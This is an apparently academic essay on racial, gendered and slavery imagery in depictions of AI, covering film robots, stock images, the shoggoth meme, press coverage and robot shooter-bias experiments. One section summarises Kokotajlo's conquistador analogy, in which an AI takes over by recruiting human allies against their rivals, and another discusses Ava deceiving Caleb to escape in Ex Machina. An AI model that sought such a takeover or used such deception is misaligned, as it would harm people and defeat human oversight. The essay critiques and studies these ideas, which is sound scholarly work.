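Of the eighteen pictures from the "artificial intelligence robot" search, she reads fourteen as male, with heavy brows, square jaws and broad shoulders. Several rest their chins on their hands like Rodin's *Thinker*, and none smiles. By contrast, voice assistants mostly sound female and patient, and the maker of the robot Sophia has said he modelled her partly on Audrey Hepburn and his wife. Companies therefore tend to market AI as a helpful white woman, although people imagine it as a solitary white man thinking. Park's point weakens the idea that designers simply copy themselves, because many of the designers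 of these female machines are men.

Park also points out that "some white AI isn't intelligent". Film-makers use white child robots to suggest innocence, and the ageing android Odi in *Humans* is forgetful and faces disposal. She also argues that some AI regarded as white isn't white. The robot Maria in *Metropolis* dances in a club named after Tokyo's red-light district and appears as the whore of Babylon, and Park sees her as an antisemitic contrast to the pure, Christian human Maria. She describes the Terminator as a "dark" character who moves in shadow with glowing red eyes, and reads the film as a story about savages overtaking white humanity.

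In a footnote, Cave and Dihal's reply, *Race and AI* (2021), disputes the reading of the Terminator as a dark horde. Following Dyer, it interprets Schwarzenegger's sculpted body as the triumph of mind over flesh, which it treats as a white ideal. It adds that the Terminators need to pass as white to reach their targets. But if critics can read the same actor as either white supremacy or a dark horde, his race is not much evidence for either reading. The Terminators would also seem to need only to pass as human, not specifically as white, for most of what they do.

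Their main reply to Park is better. They agree that white machines come in many kinds, but argue that this is to be expected. In Western culture, they say, white characters can be heroes, thugs or innocent children without representing their race, while characters of colour get a narrower set of parts. Their claim is now that clever and powerful machines are nearly always white, not that every white machine is clever and powerful. This is easier to defend, and counting examples could still refute it.

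Cave and Dihal's example is *Ex Machina* (2014), in which Nathan, an engineer, invites Caleb, a programmer, to test whether Nathan's android Ava seems human. Ava is white, eloquent and inventive, and she manipulates Caleb into helping her escape. Kyoko, who looks East Asian, serves food and never speaks. Nathan says she doesn't understand English. Caleb watches him abuse her for spilling wine, and only later learns that she is also an android. Cave and Dihal call this a second Turing test, a test of whether a machine can pass for human. In their reading, Kyoko passes because Caleb finds it believable that a real Asian woman would live like that. Jasmine, an earlier android who is Black, appears only briefly and has no head.

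Ex Machina plainly shows a racial hierarchy among its women, but it is less clear whether the film endorses it. Nathan designed all these women, and a film can show its villain ranking women by race without agreeing with him. Cave and Dihal also say that the viewer, like Caleb, doesn't question Kyoko's position, but confirming this would require evidence from actual viewers.

Kyoko is a further difficulty, because she is an enslaved machine who isn't white and who turns on her master. Park describes her as instrumental in destroying Nathan but still voiceless and servile to the end, since she dies helping Ava escape. *Ex Machina* therefore does include the rebel that the slave-revolt reading predicts, but only the white machine gets away. Of these films, it offers the best support for the idea that audiences reserve success for a white machine, though it is one film and Ava wants her freedom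 more than she wants to rule anybody.

Park thinks more diverse casting would not fix the underlying problem. Darth Vader has a Black actor's voice, but this hardly makes *Star Wars* less imperial. She argues that uprising stories also show white people's fear of their "own monstrosity", meaning that they remind white audiences of what slaveholders did. On this view, the stories evoke slavery through the audience's guilt rather than the rebel's skin color. That would explain why replicants are white without any theory about superlatives. But the explanation would be hard to test, because a rebel of any race could prompt the guilt.

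Cave and Dihal agree that casting has limits, and describe a dilemma from the philosopher Robert Sparrow. Designers reinforce the link between whiteness and intelligence if they make robots white, but present people of colour as servants to order about if they make robots any other race. Sparrow would prefer to avoid giving robots a race, or even a human shape. Cave and Dihal worry that this would lose something, because a study found that people, especially Black participants, felt closer to a chatbot that seemed to share their race. They suggest that writers could instead criticize the stereotypes openly, or cast actors of colour as powerful machines.

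Both of Cave and Dihal's examples count against their earlier essay, which called a Black machine that surpasses white people "unimaginable" to a white audience. In *Westworld*, Thandiwe Newton plays Maeve, a brothel madam in a theme park who leads the androids' liberation. In *Outside the Wire* (2021), Anthony Mackie plays an android soldier who outfights and outthinks the people around him and eventually tries to fire a nuclear missile at the United States. They could fairly say that these are late exceptions, made after critics had begun to complain about the pattern, but "unusual" would still have been a better word than "unimaginable".

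### White plastic

Welsh, a programmer trained in philosophy, is much less sympathetic in Quillette's *The White of the AI*. His main complaint is that there is too little evidence. He counts 39 images in the 2020 essay: 35 search results, two book covers, one real robot and one actress altered to look like a robot. The eighteen results for "artificial intelligence robot" show fewer than ten different robots, because several are the same model from another angle. Most are posed digital artwork. In the other search, he finds two white plastic bodies, one white hand and a lot of blue.

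Welsh is right that the sample is small, and because some robots are repeated, it is even smaller than it looks. He also accuses Cave and Dihal of leaving out *Westworld* and the Pepper robot because these would spoil their case, but they discuss both. His criticism is stronger on Kyoko, whom they discussed only in 2021, and on Hiroshi Ishiguro, a Japanese roboticist who builds androids in his own likeness. Welsh also says that the large number of Indian and Chinese people working in AI would refute their argument, but their essay is about how people picture AI, not who makes it.

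His alternative explanation is that white is an ordinary color for plastic things. He writes that a white robot evokes race not much more than a white bathtub or fridge does. Illustrators like blue backgrounds for technology, and white stands out against blue. One could add that white suggests cleanliness in a machine meant for kitchens and hospitals. This probably explains much of why Nao and Pepper are white. Cave and Dihal rely here on Christoph Bartneck and his colleagues, who wrote that such robots are "presumably White". That is an assumption, since the experiment those researchers ran used human skin tones and not the white of a fridge.

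Cave and Dihal mention that Western culture has long associated whiteness with cleanliness and purity, and that racists exploited the association. So the convention may have a racial history of its own, but that history would apply to fridges as well and would have nothing to do with intelligence.

The convention of making appliances such as fridges in pale plastic can't explain faces, which are the best part of Cave and Dihal's evidence. They observe that the more human a pictured machine looks, the more its features look white. The convention also can't explain why film-makers cast Rutger Hauer, a white actor. For faces and casting, the serious alternative to the white racial frame is the general habit of picturing people as white.

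### Searches and image generators since 2020

Nobody seems to have published a systematic count in 2025 or 2026 of the apparent race of machines in stock libraries or AI-generated pictures. In *Images of AI*, Vrabič Dežman (2025) came closest to repeating Cave and Dihal's first search. He searched Google Images for "artificial intelligence" on 14 January 2025 and found brains, the colour blue and white humanoid robots. The look had therefore lasted nearly five years, through the arrival of ChatGPT. He doesn't say how many of the robots had faces a viewer would call white.

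He adds that the anonymous workers who make stock images live mostly in the global South. If so, the stock images can't be explained directly by white designers making images in their own likeness. The illustrators presumably make what sells to editors and companies, and search engines then rank familiar images higher.

Image generators could entrench this further, because developers train them on existing pictures and people then publish the results. AI as Normal Technology's *Generative AI models generate AI hype* reported an early test in which over 90 per cent of the pictures Stable Diffusion produced for prompts about AI contained humanoids. When Vrabič Dežman asked ChatGPT for an image of artificial intelligence in January 2025, he got a metallic humanoid with a transparent, glowing brain and no clear race. Tania Duarte, who campaigns for better pictures of AI, told Capacity Media's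 *AI's image problem* that YouTubers and bloggers now use generators to spread the old clichés in more colours, so that "you might get an orange robot as well as a white robot". Orange robots fit a design convention more easily than a racial one.

Large publications seem to be choosing better images. Duarte sees good images in them that were once very rare, and Getty Images' *From Humanoid to Human* describes brands moving away from humanoid robots and towards people. Academic studies of news pictures have mostly examined other topics. In *The thousand faces of images in AI news*, Zhai, Guo and colleagues (2025) used software to group a large collection of images and reported frames concerning psychological distance, the relationship between people and machines, and sensationalism.

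Audits of how image generators depict people at least supply the comparison that Cave and Dihal lacked. *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (2023) found that Stable Diffusion's default person is a light-skinned Western man. A generator with that default will probably give a humanlike robot a white face, whether or not anyone associates intelligence with whiteness.

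*Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) reports on 8,000 pictures of people at work from four versions of Stable Diffusion. Software classified 59.1 per cent of the people as white overall, and the share rose from 56.7 per cent in the oldest version to 62 per cent in the newest. These are older, open models, so the figures may not hold for the best current generators. The differences between jobs only partly match the ranking that Cave and Dihal describe, which would make the jobs people associate with intelligence the whitest. Judges were the whitest, at 68.8 per cent, but receptionists (66.8 per cent) and hair stylists (65.5) were well above scientists (54.2) and engineers (50.5), largely because the models often drew people in technical jobs as Asian.

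## Slavery, conquest and monsters in writing about AI risk

Most people who make stock images and cast film robots take no part in the debate about AI risk. If ideas of slavery and conquest shape that debate, they should also appear in what its participants write. They do, sometimes very openly, but participants use them for different purposes. The most notorious comparison between robots and slaves comes from a writer who thinks robots are tools that nobody needs to fear or pity.

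### Wiener on wages and control

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, compared machines with slaves in two separate arguments. The earlier one is about wages, and in it machines harm human workers just by being cheap. In a passage from *Cybernetics* (1948) that appears in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he writes that automation gives people "mechanical slaves". Their labour has most of the economic properties of slave labour without the cruelty, but anyone who competes with it has to accept a slave's conditions. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he calls the automatic machine "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor" and predicts mass unemployment. In his *Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, the head of the car workers' union, he worried that if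 he stood aside, people less friendly to organized labour would develop his ideas.

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, uses the comparison again to discuss control. He argues that a machine may act so fast that its makers understand what it is doing only when it is too late. This was his answer to people who thought that we can always step in and change what machines do because we build them. Under the heading "Man and Slave", he writes that slavery is self-contradictory as well as cruel. An owner wants a slave who is both intelligent enough to help and subservient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposes that clever Greek philosophers must often have dominated the less intelligent Romans who owned them. He adds that as machines improve, the dominance of machines that Samuel Butler foresaw comes nearer.

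Here the slave comparison is a weak part of the argument for the risk. A Greek philosopher was hard to control because he was a person with wishes of his own. It doesn't follow that an intelligent machine would be hard to control, unless its aims also differ from its owner's. If the orthogonality thesis is true, a machine could in principle be extremely intelligent and have obedience as its only goal. Critics who suspect that people project the psychology of slaves onto machines can fairly cite this passage.

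But Wiener's warning doesn't depend on the comparison with slavery. He describes programs that learn to beat their own programmers at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He imagines a machine that learns warfare from a war game whose rules for victory don't match what the country wants, so it wins on points but sacrifices the country's survival. In another example, a bottle factory told to maximize production bankrupts its owner by filling his warehouse with bottles he can't sell. None of these machines resents anyone. The Greek slave doesn't revolt either, and he is a poor stand-in for the rebels of Haiti because he and his owner are both ancient Europeans.

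Later readers have picked different parts of Wiener's article. *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out how much he has in common with the forum's own writing on AI risk. It goes straight from the war game to the sorcerer's apprentice, skipping the passage on slavery between them. *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, a piece of journalism from Freethink, includes that passage. Two readers are too few to establish a pattern, but the LessWrong post, which is closer to the risk debate, could evidently make its comparison without the slavery passage.

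### Bryson's servants and Bostrom's genies

In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued that people should build, sell and legally treat robots as slaves, not companions. She used "slaves" to mean "servants you own". She thinks having servants is good as long as nobody is dehumanized, and that a robot can be a servant without being a person.

Her argument is mainly about human responsibility. If an army can say that a robot decided to shoot, the commanders who deployed it can escape blame. She compares this to blaming the abuses at Abu Ghraib on a few privates. She also thinks that people have limited time and affection, and that spending them on robots may leave less for one another. She therefore thinks builders have a duty to make robots to which nobody owes anything. A robot's memories should be backed up and its body should be replaceable, so that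 no one hesitates over whether to save a person or a robot from a fire.

Bryson's argument leaves no room for a revolt. She writes of robots that "we determine their goals and desires", so a robot could mind being a servant only if someone had built it to mind. People who worry about misalignment dispute that we have this control, but Bryson uses the slave as an image of control that succeeds. It is therefore a misunderstanding to treat her title as evidence that fear of slaves lies behind fear of AI.

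The title caused Bryson trouble anyway. She recalls in *The Robot Uprising*, an episode of the podcast Imaginary Worlds, that she chose it after an earlier paper on the same theme failed to attract attention. In *Clones should not be slaves*, Bryson (2015) explains that she had assumed everyone agrees that humans cannot be slaves, so calling robots slaves would make it clear that they aren't human. She later realized that nobody can use the word without invoking its human history, and she dropped the line from her talks. She adds that the robots of *R.U.R.* and the replicants of *Blade Runner* are really modified clones, and that owning them would be wrong. This is close to Dihal's view that a machine with the right kind of mind might be justified in rebelling, but Bryson concludes that nobody should manufacture such a machine.

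Nick Bostrom uses the language of service less directly. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he distinguishes between an oracle, which answers questions, a genie, which carries out a command and then waits for the next one, and a sovereign, which pursues a broad mandate without waiting for orders. He uses these types to compare ways of keeping a powerful system under control, and they at least partly evoke mastery and obedience. The genie is the closest to a slave. In the *Arabian Nights* story that Wiener cites, a fisherman frees an imprisoned genie and finds that it has vowed to destroy him.

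Unlike that genie, the type of AI that Bostrom calls a genie doesn't need a grievance. He takes from folklore the problem of a servant who does exactly what you say. A genie that follows commands literally may cause a disaster, and one that understands what its master really wants, and acts on it, is already close to being a sovereign. Bostrom's comparison would still hold if he called the same system a "command-executing system", though the label "genie" makes it easy to imagine a resentful captive, and some readers probably do.

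### Kokotajlo's conquistadors

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) explicitly uses three European conquerors as historical cases for thinking about AI. Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires, and Afonso de Albuquerque captured ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, was answering people who thought an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. He thinks the conquerors show that a small group with some advantages in technology and strategy can win from a much weaker starting position.

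This argument depends on Cortés's allies. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops at the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors fighting alongside them. Many of these warriors came from Tlaxcala, a city that had been considering rebellion before it sheltered Cortés. Afterwards the Spanish broke their treaties with these allies and ruled them too. The comparison implies that an AI wouldn't have to defeat humanity by itself if it could find people willing to help it against their rivals.

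Kokotajlo's comparison casts the AI as Cortés and humanity as the Aztecs and Tlaxcalans, so it has the same structure as a story of reverse colonization. It is better evidence of colonial thinking in the risk debate than anything Ali quotes, but it is less clear what it shows about Kokotajlo's motives. He uses the conquests to argue that a takeover is feasible, and they don't explain why an AI would want one. He also doesn't attribute the Spanish victory to superior minds, a belief that Cave thinks lies behind the dread of AI. He admits he is uncertain how the conquistadors won, and his account includes treachery, smallpox and local politics.

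Kokotajlo wrote that he was not a historian, that the cases prove nothing about AI, and that by calling the conquerors successful he meant only that they achieved their goals. When readers objected that epidemics explained much of that success, he conceded that some background disarray may be necessary. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said he had since read some history books and his overall opinion hadn't changed. A critic could still object that the post treats one of history's great crimes as a lesson in strategy. Kokotajlo could accept that complaint about tone and sympathy without giving up his point about allies.

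### The shoggoth

The shoggoth, the image that people in AI have adopted most, comes from a story about a slave revolt. In H. P. Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness* (written in 1931, published in 1936), two explorers in Antarctica find the ruined city of an extraterrestrial race, the Elder Things or Old Ones. The Old Ones manufactured shoggoths as slaves and controlled them by hypnosis. Shoggoths were shapeless masses that could grow whatever organs a task required. Eventually they developed a mind whose "occasionally stubborn volition echoed the will of the Old Ones without always obeying it", and they turned on their masters.

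Lovecraft was a racist, and his narrator admires the Old Ones, who enslaved the shoggoths. "Whatever they had been, they were men!" he exclaims. The story is therefore an excellent source for a critic looking for the slaveholder's fear in AI culture. But *The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think*, a Substack essay, points out that Lovecraft gives the shoggoths no motive for revolting. The essay likens their war to the malfunction of a badly calibrated machine. On that reading, the shoggoths resemble the misaligned systems of the risk debate more than the robots of *R.U.R.* However, an author who sympathized with slaveholders also had an obvious reason to leave out the slaves' motives.

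The meme began as a crude black and white drawing that a user called Tetraspace posted on X on 31 December 2022, a month after the release of ChatGPT. It shows two nearly identical monsters covered in eyes. The left one is labeled "GPT-3", after an OpenAI language model. The right one is labeled "GPT-3 + RLHF" and wears a small smiley-face mask. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The joke is that this training makes the model seem friendly without changing what lies underneath. According to the Substack essay, Tetraspace wanted a recognizable image for "something inhuman and incomprehensible" and thought of a shoggoth, without giving slavery as a reason.

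Goujon and Ricci's *Shoggoth with Smiley Face* (2024) is the most thorough study of the meme. They searched X for posts that combined "shoggoth" with terms such as "AI" or "RLHF" and found 2,520. Removing irrelevant posts left 1,271, with 630 images, dating from February 2014 to January 2024. They used software to arrange the images by visual similarity and distinguished sixteen groups, including soft toys, scientific references and masks. They also read blogs, forum discussions and press articles to find out where different versions of the meme came from and how people used them.

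People connected shoggoths with AI before Tetraspace drew one. In June 2015 someone posted a picture on Reddit that looked like several animals melted together, made with a Google technique that became known as DeepDream. One commenter asked whether the computer had created a shoggoth. For the next seven years people mostly used the word for pictures with too many eyes or tentacles. The monster came to stand for the model itself only with Tetraspace's drawing.

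Goujon and Ricci found that people used the meme in two ways. Some used it to show that they belonged to a community that reads LessWrong, follows news about alignment and enjoys obscure jokes. Others used it to explain how developers build a chatbot. In a popular version from February 2023, the monstrous body stands for the first stage of training, on a huge quantity of internet text. A human face growing out of it stands for a second stage, on a smaller set of examples, and the smiley stands for RLHF. Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, based a series of posts on this picture, and the series received nearly 700,000 views.

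All these users seem to invoke the shoggoth mainly to convey opacity. In a first close reading of their material, the two researchers found that people used it to describe systems they considered opaque, mysterious and dangerous. The researchers think slavery is in the background, because Lovecraft's Old Ones are killed by creatures they made to serve them, and some AI researchers foresee the same fate for humanity. But they contrast the meme with Elizabeth Bear's *Shoggoths in Bloom* (2008), in which a Black professor who faces racism studies the creatures. Bear was deliberately answering Lovecraft's prejudices, which the meme's makers weren't trying to do.

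None of the sixteen groups is about slavery or revolt. This is only weak evidence that users weren't thinking about those themes, since software that sorts pictures by appearance can't detect a theme that nobody drew. Searching the text of the 1,271 posts for words such as "slave", "servant" and "rebel" would be an easy way to estimate how many users had the backstory in mind. Some outsiders certainly had it in mind. In *Behold the AI Shoggoth*, Farrell and Shalizi (2023) told readers of The Economist that shoggoths were artificial servants that rebelled, and attributed the meme's success to Silicon Valley rationalists' fear that AI will displace or destroy us. That may be true of the people who first took up the meme, but it explains the soft toys less well.

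Some users identified with the monster, and it would be odd to call this fear of an alien race or a rebellious servant. In January 2023 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander argued in his newsletter that the older categories of agent, oracle and genie no longer suited language models. He saw a model instead as a simulator that can produce many characters, and added that people are rather similar, since upbringing trains us much as RLHF trains a chatbot. Goujon and Ricci report that some neurodivergent or very shy people saw the mask as an image of the one society makes them wear.

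The best evidence in the meme for the gender reading is the group of images they call "Shoggoth GF", short for girlfriend. They interpret these images as reducing women to AI systems that pretend to listen while hiding a manipulative and toxic nature. The idea that a woman's charm conceals something monstrous is much older than language models, and Huyssen finds it in the robot of *Metropolis*. But the images, as they describe them, use a joke about chatbots to insult girlfriends, which doesn't show that their makers feared chatbots because they feared women. The study also gives no figure for how many of the 630 images belong to this group.

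### The octopus

In *The Octopus Is Back* (2024), Antoinette Burton, a historian of British imperialism, proposes a different origin for the monster. She observes that the octopus has stood for world domination for at least 150 years. The Victorian satirist Fred W. Rose put it on his war maps. A cartoon from the 1880s gives it the head of John Bull, the typical Englishman, and shows its arms gripping India, Egypt, Jamaica and Malta. German and Japanese media later borrowed the figure. Burton thinks people in technology know too little of this history, and that the amusing creature distracts them from the harm AI does, for example when software refers fewer Black patients than white ones for further care.

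Burton's history of the octopus is good, but its connection to the meme is weak. She concedes that a shoggoth is not exactly an octopus and that the imperial tradition isn't visible in how people use the meme now. Goujon and Ricci trace the drawing's outline to a more immediate source, a sea monster in the webcomic *Homestuck*, whose author worked in the same crude Microsoft Paint style. Burton is in effect recommending that people see an empire when they look at the meme. That may help draw attention to who controls AI, but it isn't evidence that anyone already sees an empire in it.

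She also never mentions that shoggoths are slaves who revolt, which would make her reading much harder to maintain. The imperial octopus is a master whose victims are its colonies, while the shoggoth is a slave whose victims are its owners, so critics can derive opposite racial meanings from the same tentacles. *The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think* treats the revolt as a reason to treat the machine better, as well as to fear it. It describes the creation of the shoggoths as the greatest injustice done to them, and supports AI safety work partly so that humanity makes worthy successors instead of miserable slaves.

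### Who speaks in British newspapers

Memes circulate mostly among people who already follow AI. Andrea Horváthová's master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (2025), looked at what reached the general public. It uses critical discourse analysis, the close study of how wording in texts expresses and sustains relations of power. Horváthová searched a newspaper database for British articles about AI as a threat to human existence, from 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT came out, to 30 May 2023. Of the 423 results, she kept 196 relevant articles from 33 newspapers.

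She then analysed five of them, from the Daily Mail, The Independent, The Guardian, The Times and Scotland's Herald. She tried to cover the different kinds of newspaper and opinion, and stopped adding articles when more seemed to bring nothing new. For each article she studied the wording, then how it was produced and whom it quoted, and then how it fitted into wider social structures.

Her most useful finding is that these articles explain very little. They usually quote somebody important on the risk and then move on to jobs, regulation or competition with China. They quote Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Geoffrey Hinton, among others, and the writers hardly question the speakers' motives, except in The Guardian's opinion piece. All the sources are men from the global North. One of the few women in the five articles appears because someone misused her picture.

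This supports the critics' complaint about who gets to speak, but not the inference that the coverage expresses male fear. The Guardian's piece, whose sources are also all men, dismisses the danger of extinction as a distraction. Horváthová also doesn't compare this coverage with other news. An earlier study she cites, by Brennen and colleagues, covered British reporting on AI in general during the first eight months of 2018. A third of the sources in that reporting came from industry, nearly twice as many as from universities, and 12 per cent of the articles mentioned Musk. Reporters apparently relied on the same kind of people before existential risk became a popular subject.

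One sentence in the sample, from the Daily Mail, fits the slave-revolt reading: "Are we creating a monster that will enslave rather than serve us?" Horváthová treats it as a device for creating suspense and doesn't connect it with the history of slavery. She says that race needs more attention than she gave it. The other comparisons she reports are mostly with nuclear weapons, an arms race and aliens. Her title emphasizes science fiction, but she acknowledges that the articles don't mention it very often. The one she describes as comparing AI with *Star Trek* and *Terminator 2* is the sceptical piece in The Guardian. She relies mainly on previous scholarship to link AI risk with older fiction.

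Horváthová acknowledges that five articles, less than 3 per cent of her 196, don't capture the full range of opinion. She also says that her left-wing politics and her scepticism about corporate power and the media influenced her questions, and that she opposes the focus on distant outcomes. These views don't make her findings false, and she discloses more than most commentators on either side. But a researcher with other politics might have read The Independent's report of a warning by AI scientists as ordinary news. Horváthová also wrongly credits Bostrom with founding the Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark and others founded. The error matters because she argues that effective altruists influence the coverage without the newspapers naming their movement.

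### Images and persuasion

Studies of this kind can show which words people use and whom newspapers quote. Goujon and Ricci can date the appearance of the shoggoth meme, and a full count of Horváthová's 196 articles could show whether "enslave" is common or used by only one journalist. Whom reporters quote matters because those people have a better chance of influencing regulation. But a writer may adopt an image long after becoming convinced that AI is dangerous. Bostrom and others were writing about AI alignment years before anyone drew a shoggoth in a mask, so the meme can't explain why they were worried.

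The image could still have persuaded newcomers, and these studies would not show it. The view count on Toner's posts doesn't distinguish people who became afraid from those who learned how RLHF works or those who scrolled past. Horváthová recommends research on audiences for this reason. Researchers would have to ask people what they believed before and after seeing the image, and compare them with others who read the same explanation without it.

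Authors can't reliably judge the effect of their own metaphors either. Bryson called robots slaves to emphasize that they aren't people. In 2016 she was still arguing on Twitter with a man who objected that nobody should call a sentient robot a slave. She agreed that nobody should own such a robot, and noted that people who had read past her title already knew this.

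## Experiments and surveys on race, gender and threatening machines

Psychologists and roboticists have tested parts of these readings on people who don't write about AI. They have timed how quickly people shoot robots of different colours, counted insults under videos of androids, and asked whether worry about automation turns people against immigrants. Nearly all of this work is about prejudice towards robots or other people, with very little on the fear of robots that the lost-dominance readings are supposed to explain.

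### The shooter task

The best-known experiments use a video game that Joshua Correll and his colleagues published in 2002. Pictures of Black and white men appear, each holding either a gun or something harmless, such as a wallet. Players have to shoot the armed men and spare the others. In Correll's study, players were faster to shoot an armed man if he was Black and faster to spare an unarmed man if he was white. Psychologists call this pattern shooter bias.

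In *Robots and racism*, Bartneck, Yogeeswaran and colleagues (2018) added robots to the game. Half of their pictures came from Correll's experiment, and the other half showed the Nao robot in colours that matched Black or white skin. According to *Study* (Miller, 2019), a news report on the research, the players were 163 Americans, 126 of them white. They showed shooter bias towards the robots as well as the men.

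The researchers also asked people what race the robots were. Cave and Dihal report that, across the experiments, between 53 and 70 per cent chose the race the robot's colour was based on, and between 7 and 20 per cent chose "does not apply". These figures are good evidence that people can sort robots by race when asked, but weaker evidence that they do it unprompted, because offering a list of races encourages people to pick one.

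News coverage sometimes overstated the result. The World Economic Forum (2019) reported that players shot unarmed black robots more often than unarmed white ones, but the abstract of *Robots and racism* reports a difference only in reaction times.

Ogunyale, Bryant and Howard (2018), in *Does Removing Stereotype Priming Remove Bias?*, objected that the experiment had itself prompted participants to think about race. Before playing, participants had answered questions about Black and white Americans, which could have brought to mind the stereotypes the game was supposed to detect, an effect psychologists call priming. Ogunyale and colleagues ran a test without those questions, in which 198 people watched videos of a small robot acting happy or angry. About half saw a white robot and the rest a black one. People recognized anger 64.2 per cent of the time in the black robot and 58.7 per cent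 of the time in the white one, and recognized happiness about half the time in both. The researchers found no significant overall difference, and took this as support for their view that people who haven't been primed judge robots by their behavior.

That conclusion goes too far, because they had no primed group to compare with, and reading a robot's mood is a different task from deciding in under a second whether to shoot it. Their objection to the original experiment was still good, and two of its researchers took it seriously.

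Addison, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2019), in *Robots Can Be More Than Black And White*, repeated the game with robots only and asked about the robots' race only afterwards, though they seem to have asked players their own race beforehand, as Ogunyale and colleagues did. Of the 106 players, 84 were white. Shooter bias partly reappeared. Players took longer to hold fire on an unarmed dark robot than on an unarmed pale one, by about five milliseconds in the first half of the game and eight in the second, in decisions that took over six-tenths of a second. The pattern is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.008), and psychologists usually call an effect of this size (η² = 0.066) medium. But players shot armed robots equally fast whatever their colour, and they made no more mistakes with dark robots than with pale ones.

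In a second experiment, with 312 players, Addison and colleagues added brown robots and two more robot models. Shooter bias disappeared both overall and for Nao, the robot that had produced it before. They write in the abstract that the new colour removed the bias "entirely", but they report in a footnote that players who saw a model called Robosapien still took longer to spare the dark version than the brown or white one.

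Addison and colleagues suspect that adding the brown robots weakened the bias, a reasonable guess that they say needs more work. They compared two experiments that also differed in length and in the number of backgrounds, so a proper test would assign people at random to games with and without brown robots. So far, the evidence for shooter bias against robots is a difference of a few milliseconds, which disappeared for most of the robots when the game was changed.

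Even a large and reliable bias would be hard to connect with takeover. The game was designed to detect a stereotype about Black men and guns, and a player who hesitates over a dark robot with a soda can isn't worried about robots taking over. In Scientific American's *Do robots have a race problem?*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow, a co-author of the 2018 study, does describe fears of robot uprising as essentially fears of slave revolt and of workers seizing the means of production. But he bases that view on the history of robots in fiction, and the experiment doesn't test it.

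In *Do robots have race?*, Sparrow (2019) explains why colour may be the wrong thing to vary. Engineers mostly build robots with white surfaces, but fiction has given robots the role of slaves, so he thinks they have white bodies and "servile (read 'Black') souls". He says experiments are needed to find out whether people respond more to the body or to the role. The shooter task changes only the body. An experimenter testing the slave-revolt reading would have to change the role as well. For example, they could tell some participants that a company owns the robot and punishes it for refusing to work, then ask how likely it is to turn on people.

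Sparrow also suggests ways to avoid priming. Researchers could hide a question about race among questions about other traits, or ask people to describe a robot in their own words and see whether they mention race.

### What people write under videos of androids

YouTube comments come close to Sparrow's second suggestion, because nobody asks the commenters about race. In *Robots Racialized in the Likeness of Marginalized Social Identities*, Strait, Sánchez Ramos and colleagues (2018) collected comments on three videos of female androids, one that looked Black, one Asian and one white, and on videos of three famous women. Six assistants who didn't know the hypothesis marked a comment as dehumanizing if it was sexually objectifying, racist or abusive.

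| Appearance | Android | Dehumanizing comments | Woman | Dehumanizing comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Bina48 | 42% of 90 | Beyoncé Knowles | 11% of 181 |
| Asian | Yangyang | 36% of 76 | Liu Wen | 17% of 46 |
| White | Nadine | 18% of 162 | Cameron Diaz | 13% of 122 |

The Black android, Bina48, attracted 2.3 times the share of dehumanizing comments that the white android, Nadine, did. The Asian android, Yangyang, attracted 1.93 times Nadine's share. Comments on Bina48 were also more hostile than comments on Nadine, while comments on Yangyang and Nadine were about equally hostile.

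These are large differences, but each race is represented by one robot in one video. The researchers had little choice, because they knew of only one android made to look Black. Bina48 also differs from Nadine in more than race, since she is a talking head, according to Sparrow. The comparison with human women complicates the finding too. If commenters simply treated androids as they treat women of the same race, Knowles should have attracted more abuse than Diaz, but she attracted slightly less. Her fame may have protected her, and the researchers acknowledge that celebrity could have made the comments on all three women kinder.

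The comments the researchers describe express more contempt than fear. One person said a robot was cool and then asked whether he could have sex with it, which the researchers counted as positive in tone and dehumanizing in content. People sometimes both despise and fear a group, as slaveholders did, but it isn't possible to tell from a count of insults whether the people who wrote them expected the robot to take over.

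An earlier study by the same laboratory did look for that expectation. In *The Public's Perception of Humanlike Robots*, Strait, Aguillon and colleagues (2017) collected 1,200 comments on 24 videos, 12 of mechanical-looking robots and 12 of very humanlike ones. They recorded whether commenters mentioned a "technology takeover", in which robots become sentient and rebel. Explicit fears of takeover correlated moderately with people's emotional responses to the robots, regardless of how humanlike the robots were.

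They also found that sexual comments about female robots outnumbered comments about robots looking eerie, becoming sentient or replacing people combined. This fits poorly with the theory that men fear the machine as a woman out of control. Most of the commenters who noticed that a robot was female seem to have treated it as something to use. A critic could reply that men cope with their fear of women through sexual contempt, but then it is hard to think of a comment that would count against the theory.

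YouTube comments are a poor sample of anyone's beliefs, since people write them to amuse or shock strangers. The study also doesn't compare the fears of men with those of women, or of white commenters with those of others. It can show how often commenters mentioned takeover, but not whether those who did had dominance to lose. Strait and colleagues were cautious about where the fear comes from. They mention *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, but add that there was no evidence yet that such stories had led to actual fears of robots.

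### Robots at work

Recent experiments have studied which robots people choose for jobs, rather than which they shoot. *From Human Bias to Robot Choice* (He, Zhang and Barfield, 2025) showed 421 Americans pictures of a building site, a hospital, a home tutoring session and a sports field, with no people in them. For each place, participants chose one of six robots that were identical except for colour. Four had human skin tones, from light to dark, and the others were silver and teal. The sample had nearly equal numbers of Black, Latino, white and Asian participants, a considerable improvement on the mostly white samples in the shooter experiments.

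Silver and teal robots were popular in every setting and made up roughly half of all choices, according to Scientific American. Among the robots with skin tones, participants favoured light ones for the hospital and tutoring. They chose dark ones most often for the building site and the sports field, and least often for the hospital.

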